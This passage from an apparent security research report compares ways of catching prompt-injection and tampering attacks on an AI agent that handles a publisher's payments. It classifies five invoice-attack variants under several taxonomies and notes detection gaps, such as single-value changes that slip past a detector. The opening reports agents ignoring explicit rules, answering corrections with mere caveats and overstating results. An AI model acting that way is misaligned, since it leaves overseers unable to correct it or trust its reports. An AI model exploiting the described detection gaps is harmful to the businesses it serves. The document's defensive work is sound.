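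The overseer's corrections in the outer loop are supposed to change what the agent does next, but in this experiment they mostly changed the wording. In AI as Normal Technology, the researchers report that the agents responded to negative feedback by adding caveats to their existing findings. The agents also ignored explicit rules, such as a limit on the length of the paper.

An agent's ordinary overstatement makes attacks harder to spot. The manager can't treat every rosy report as a sign of an attack, and once she is used to them, she has little reason to look twice at one that an attacker has shaped. Stuxnet similarly hid its damage among routine centrifuge failures.

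### Every report or one log in ten

Suppose the publisher's agent completes 1,000 runs in a year and attackers compromise 20 of them. The manager can read all 1,000 reports, or she can pick 100 runs at random and have someone check their logs.

For the reports, we assume that the reviewer notices a compromised run as often as the HAT-Lab participants did, and that she investigates whenever she notices something. For the logs, we assume that the agent cannot alter them, and that she finds every compromise they expose. If v is the share of compromises that the logs expose, the expected number found is 20 × 0.10 × v.

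| Method | Calculation | Compromised runs found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, with the notice | 20 × 0.086 | 1.7 |
| All reports, with the reminder | 20 × 0.20 | 4.0 |
| All reports, with the alert | 20 × 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 100 random logs, v = 1 | 20 × 0.10 × 1 | 2.0 |
| 100 random logs, v = 0.5 | 20 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 1.0 |

With only a notice at the start, reading 1,000 reports finds about as many compromises as checking 100 logs, provided that the logs expose at least 86 percent of them. The two methods take equal work if checking a log takes ten times as long as reading a report. Neither is good, since each misses around 18 of the 20 compromises.

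The figure for the alert is a misleading reason to prefer reports, because in HAT-Lab the alert was meant to appear when the agent's output was suspicious, and every task contained an attack. To get the same benefit, the publisher would need software that flags the right 20 runs. With such software, it should send those 20 logs to a reviewer, who would find every compromise the logs expose, rather than rely on the manager, who would heed the alert one time in four. The reminder also appears to favor reports and needs no detector, but its effect may well fade by the five-hundredth report.

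False alarms could change the comparison more than anything in the table, but HAT-Lab cannot provide a rate for them. If the manager found something odd in 5 percent of the 980 clean runs, she would have 49 false alarms and 1.7 real discoveries, so only about one suspicion in thirty would be justified. She would probably soon stop investigating them.

The calculation also treats the 20 compromises as unrelated, although they could easily come from one attack. If the same false account number misled the agent 20 times, the agent probably wrote much the same report each time. A manager who saw nothing wrong with the first report is unlikely to object to the others. By contrast, a random sample of 100 runs has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. Finding one may be enough, because she can then search all 1,000 logs for the same account number.

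The log won't show that the number is false, so anyone checking a sampled payment should also call the supplier, using a phone number from an old paper invoice. That makes each check take longer.

Some checks don't need sampling. An ordinary program can compare every payment with the bank statement, and every address the agent has written to with a list of known contacts. Because the program doesn't rely on the agent's report, an attacker would need more than a convincing report to hide a payment or the email that leaked the customer list. The manager could then spend her time on cases a program can't judge, comparing the agent's account of a payment with the bank's record.

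## One attack sorted by every scheme

When the manager finds an unexplained payment on the bank statement, someone has to record what kind of attack caused it. The answer depends heavily on the taxonomy, as five variants of the invoice attack show.

- Planted instruction: hidden text in the invoice email makes the agent send the customer list to a stranger.
- Forged sender: lines in a stranger's email imitate a second email, from Norland Paper, that gives a new account number.
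- False lookup: a thief has changed Norland Paper's account number in the supplier records, and the bank-details tool returns the false number.
- Rewritten call: the agent requests the right transfer, but an intermediary changes the account number on the way to the payment tool.
- False report: the agent warns that the supplier's account number has changed, but an intermediary deletes the warning before the manager reads the report.

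| Variant | Robot classes, agent as surgeon | Robot classes, manager as surgeon | *AI Agent Traps* | B-I-P | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Arrives like intention manipulation, but changes the goal | Hijacking | Content injection and behavioural control | Belief from an untrusted source | Agent goal hijack |
| Forged sender | Intention manipulation | Fault inside the robot | No clear class | Belief from an untrusted source | Tool misuse |
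| False lookup | Intention manipulation | Fault inside the robot | Cognitive state | Belief from a trusted source | Tool misuse |
| Rewritten call | Intention modification | Fault inside the robot | Outside the definition | Outside the model | No clear entry |
| False report | Outside the classes | Intention manipulation | Outside the definition | Outside the model | Human-agent trust exploitation |

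The table's classifications of the five variants are this report's own, based on each scheme's published definitions. Another reader could reasonably fill in a few cells differently.

### Planted instructions as perception or as a goal

Franklin and colleagues put hidden commands under content injection, which targets the agent's perception. The HAT-Lab study also counted a planted instruction as an attack on perception, while in the B-I-P model, hidden commands are a source of bad beliefs. But Sotiropoulos and colleagues, writing for OWASP, use hidden prompts as their example of a goal hijack. Most research on these attacks seems to share OWASP's view. Of the 37 prompt injection papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 described attacks on the system's integrity, mainly by hijacking its goal or actions.

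*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) separates attacks on what an agent perceives from attacks on what it is told to do. Under that division, a planted instruction is an attack on what the agent is told to do, even if it arrives in a page the agent reads. False tool outputs are attacks on what the agent perceives.

Most of this disagreement is about whether "perception" refers to where the attacker's text enters or to what goes wrong. A company that received 30 emails with planted instructions and 10 with forged senders in a year would count 40 perception attacks if it sorted by where the text entered, and 10 if it sorted by what went wrong. Anyone comparing its figures with another company's would need to know which rule each used.

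The goal label is better for choosing a defence, because a filter for planted instructions doesn't catch a forged sender. Logs also rarely show whether the model attributed a sentence to the wrong source.

Part of the confusion also comes from treating concealment as part of an attack's class. Wang and colleagues record it separately, along with the attack's entry point and goal, so an instruction stays in the same class whether the attacker writes it in hidden white text or visible black text. By their count, the attacker's text was hidden in some way in 27 of the 37 papers and visible in the other 10.

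### The same wrong number from different places

The agent reads the same false number in every case, but the class of the false lookup depends on facts the manager may not have, such as whether a thief changed the records or the tool invented the number. Besides tool misuse and supply chain vulnerabilities, OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning could apply. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* lists the document stores that agents search under that entry, and a supplier database is arguably one of them.

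The rewritten call's class depends on when the call was changed, because B-I-P can't record a change made after its permission check. OWASP's communication entry also fits poorly, because it mainly covers messages between agents.

Whether *AI Agent Traps* covers the false report depends on who made it false. A human-in-the-loop trap uses the agent against its overseer, but here the agent wrote an honest warning and someone else removed it. *AI Agent Traps* would cover the attack if text in the invoice email had persuaded the agent to leave the warning out, even though the manager would read the same message.

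### Four criteria

A taxonomy for this work should have a category for every attack, and the categories should not overlap. People who classify the same attack independently should choose the same category, and that category should indicate a defence. Howard and Longstaff asked for all of these except the last, which matters here because the publisher needs to decide what to fix.

Overlap between categories often comes from lists that classify threats by several criteria at once. *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes a model that monitors agents for unsafe behaviour, gives the example of lists that put prompt injection, a source of risk, beside unauthorised access, a consequence. Its taxonomy therefore has three dimensions: the source of the risk, the way the agent fails, and the real-world harm.

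Separate dimensions reduce overlap but do not remove it. *AgentDoG* treats unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a way for the agent to fail in a later section. Its list of sources also has separate entries for indirect prompt injection and corrupted tool feedback. Because corrupted feedback can include hidden instructions, an instruction in a tampered tool's reply fits both entries.

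In several columns of the table, the categories are only weakly linked to defences. If the manager is treated as the surgeon, the forged sender, the false lookup and the rewritten call are all faults inside the robot, though each needs a different check. OWASP's tool misuse entry has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it covers both the forged sender and the false lookup.

### How often classifiers agree

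No published study appears to have measured how often people working independently choose the same class for an attack under the robot classes, *AI Agent Traps*, B-I-P or OWASP's list for agents. The nearest evidence comes from other taxonomies. Truong-Le and colleagues' two coders chose the same main class for 79 percent of the attacks they could compare.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers often report kappa, which corrects for it:

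κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which people agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two people agreed on 79 percent of cases and would be expected to agree on 20 percent by chance, kappa would be 0.59 / 0.80, or about 0.74. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six language models categorized jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model break its own rules. Their overall agreement was low (kappa 0.053), which the paper attributes to the large number of categories and a conservative scoring method. Kappa was at least 0.60 for narrow technical categories such as keylogging and password cracking, but 0.37 for the broad category "malware". This pattern suggests that a class like "the account number changed between request and payment" would be easier to apply than "tool misuse",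 although the jailbreaks were not attacks on agents.

OWASP's separate list for language-model applications shows a similar spread. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort thousands of public incidents into 20 categories, then compared samples with human judgements. When the models chose prompt injection, they were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when they chose weaknesses in the numerical indexes that software uses to search documents.

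The figure was 31 percent for the exposure of hidden instructions. Attackers often extract an application's hidden instructions to write a better injection, so many incidents involve both categories. Human reviewers also had trouble telling some categories apart. A deepfake video that spreads political falsehoods, for example, fits three: misinformation, abuse of AI as a weapon, and attacks through images or sound.

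Lambros and Wilson also tested 46 incidents that OWASP's agent group had collected, and reproduced 26 percent of the label assignments. This is the only such figure for agent incidents, but it is hard to interpret because the set is small, the categories were not designed for agents, and the models' mistakes count against the taxonomy.

Detailed labels are also harder to assign correctly than a simple verdict. For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 records of agents at work and labelled each unsafe one by source, failure mode and harm. Five human reviewers then audited every record. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict only 5 times, but made 165 corrections to the detailed labels, affecting 129 of the 497 unsafe records.

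Models had the same difficulty. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 73.7 percent of records as safe or unsafe, but it identified the source of the risk in only 33.6 percent of unsafe records and the failure mode in 13.5 percent. Guessing at random among the 14 failure modes would be right about 7 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a company that asks a model to sort its incidents should check the labels before counting them.

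### How much the catalogues cover

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3 percent. But the paper also reports that no framework covered a majority of the threats in any category, which seems to contradict that figure.

The explanation is probably the three-point scale, which apparently runs from 1 to 3. OWASP's 65.3 percent corresponds to an average score of 1.96 out of 3. If the scale does start at 1, a framework with the lowest score on every threat would still get 33 percent. Rescaling so that 1 counts as 0 percent and 3 as 100 percent would lower OWASP's figure to about 48 percent.

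Any such percentage also depends on the list of threats. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, which an expert reviewed, but the list still contains some repetition. For example, tools that run unseen when a user accepts a suggestion appear under two headings. The researchers also deliberately left out risks already documented for single AI models, so the scores are of little use for judging the publisher's agent, which works alone.

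OWASP has a reasonable entry for four of the five invoice variants, and *AI Agent Traps* has a class for two. Five variants of one story are not enough to rank the schemes, but a company can use them to find gaps in the scheme it has chosen.

### Attacks that change both inputs and outputs

Many taxonomies give each attack a single label. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) provides a way to test whether one label is enough. Its main dataset has 3,802 attacks on agents' tool calls. Of these, 7.2 percent altered only the inputs (the values an agent passes to a tool), 11.1 percent altered only the outputs, and 81.9 percent altered both.

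The dataset can't establish Zavrak's claim that the combination is the most common attack mode in practice. It contains an average of 48 attacks for each of its 80 tasks, so its builders must have made many variants for each task. Combining alterations quickly increases the number of variants. For example, four altered inputs and six altered outputs give 10 single attacks but 24 pairs. The 81.9 percent figure therefore probably reflects how researchers built the benchmark, and real attackers may choose their methods quite differently.

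The detection results are more useful. Zavrak trained a program to detect attacks from the content of tool calls and their results, and tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

| What the attack altered | Attacks in the test | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 527 | 86.9% |
| Outputs only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Inputs only | 57 | 36.8% |

Suppose an analyst had to give every attack one label and filed the combined attacks under "inputs". The detection rate for that class would be

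(527 × 0.869 + 57 × 0.368) / 584 = 82.0%

A thief who changed only the account number in a transfer would escape the program nearly two times in three, although the publisher would conclude that it catches most altered inputs. Zavrak suggests that replacing one value changes a call too little to stand out from normal variation. The results come from one run of the program and attacks on a single model, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

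Two labels help, but "altered input" could still mean either that an intermediary changed the account number after the model chose it or that a planted instruction led the model to choose the thief's number. Zavrak notes that indirect prompt injection also appears on the input side.

Ordinary failures are also hard to fit under one label. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies 547 problems that users of programming agents reported on GitHub. It allows several labels for each problem because many involved more than one kind of failure. Most of these combinations were unplanned, so they are better evidence than the benchmark that real cases can need several labels.

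### Position, effect and evidence

An incident record could avoid many of these problems by having separate entries for the attacker's position, the attack's effect and the evidence. The position entry would cover what the attacker could read or change. The effect entry would cover whose perception, intention or action went wrong. The evidence entry would list which sources expose the attack and which repeat the false account. None of the schemes in the first table uses this combination, and nobody has tested it.

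| Variant | Position | Effect | Exposes the attack | Repeats or misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Can send email to the publisher | Agent's intention | The mail server's list of sent messages | A report that mentions only the invoice |
| Forged sender | Can send email to the publisher | Agent's perception | The sender's address in the mail service's record | The agent's report |
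| False lookup | Can edit the supplier records | Agent's perception | A call to Norland Paper | The report and the log |
| Rewritten call | Controls the link to the payment tool | Action | The bank statement | The log, if it holds only the original request |
| False report | Controls the link to the manager | Manager's perception | The agent's original message in the log | The report that the manager reads |

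Each row differs from every other in at least one entry that matters for defence. The planted instruction and the forged sender share a position but differ in effect, while the false lookup has the same effect as the forged sender from a different position. If an attack has several effects, the investigator lists them in order. For example, a relay that changes the account number in a transfer and then restores the original number in the bank's confirmation causes a false action, then a false belief in the agent.

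Evidence needs its own entry because an attack can leave no trace where people normally check. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang et al., 2025) describes an agent that, while editing a document, runs a script that secretly creates a forbidden folder. A later step deletes the folder. The log records only that the script ran, and the folder is gone afterwards, so only a monitor that watches the files during the run can detect the violation.

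The same researchers distinguish between persuading a model to attempt something harmful, carrying out the action, and causing the harm. An investigator could note which of these occurred beside the evidence. If the bank blocks a transfer to the thief, the log shows the attempt, and the account statement shows that no money left.

Parts of the record have precedents. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps its predecessor's three main dimensions fixed and lets each setting add its own detailed categories, so results remain comparable. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) uses six dimensions, including the trust boundary and the failure mode. Its evidence dimension describes how well the research supports a finding, not what an investigator can see after an incident.

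The record meets some of the four criteria better than others. An incident can have several effects, so the number of effects will not match the number of incidents. Every entry must allow "unknown" as an answer, which means every attack can be classified but can leave an investigator with little to act on. The link to defence is fairly direct, since the position helps identify whose access to restrict, the effect helps identify what to verify before the agent acts, and the evidence shows the manager where to look.

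The main uncertainty is whether people classifying the same attack would agree. Two people with the same bank statement should agree on which account received the money, but they could easily disagree about whether a planted instruction changed the agent's goal or only one detail of its task. Failure mode is the *ATBench* label closest to an effect, and GPT-5.4 got it wrong more often than any other label.

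A small study could measure this by having several analysts independently classify the same incidents, once with the three entries and once with OWASP's list, and calculating kappa for each entry. Half the analysts could receive the logs and bank statements, and the other half only the agent's reports. Analysts with only the reports should often answer "unknown" for the position, so a confident answer from them would suggest they were guessing.
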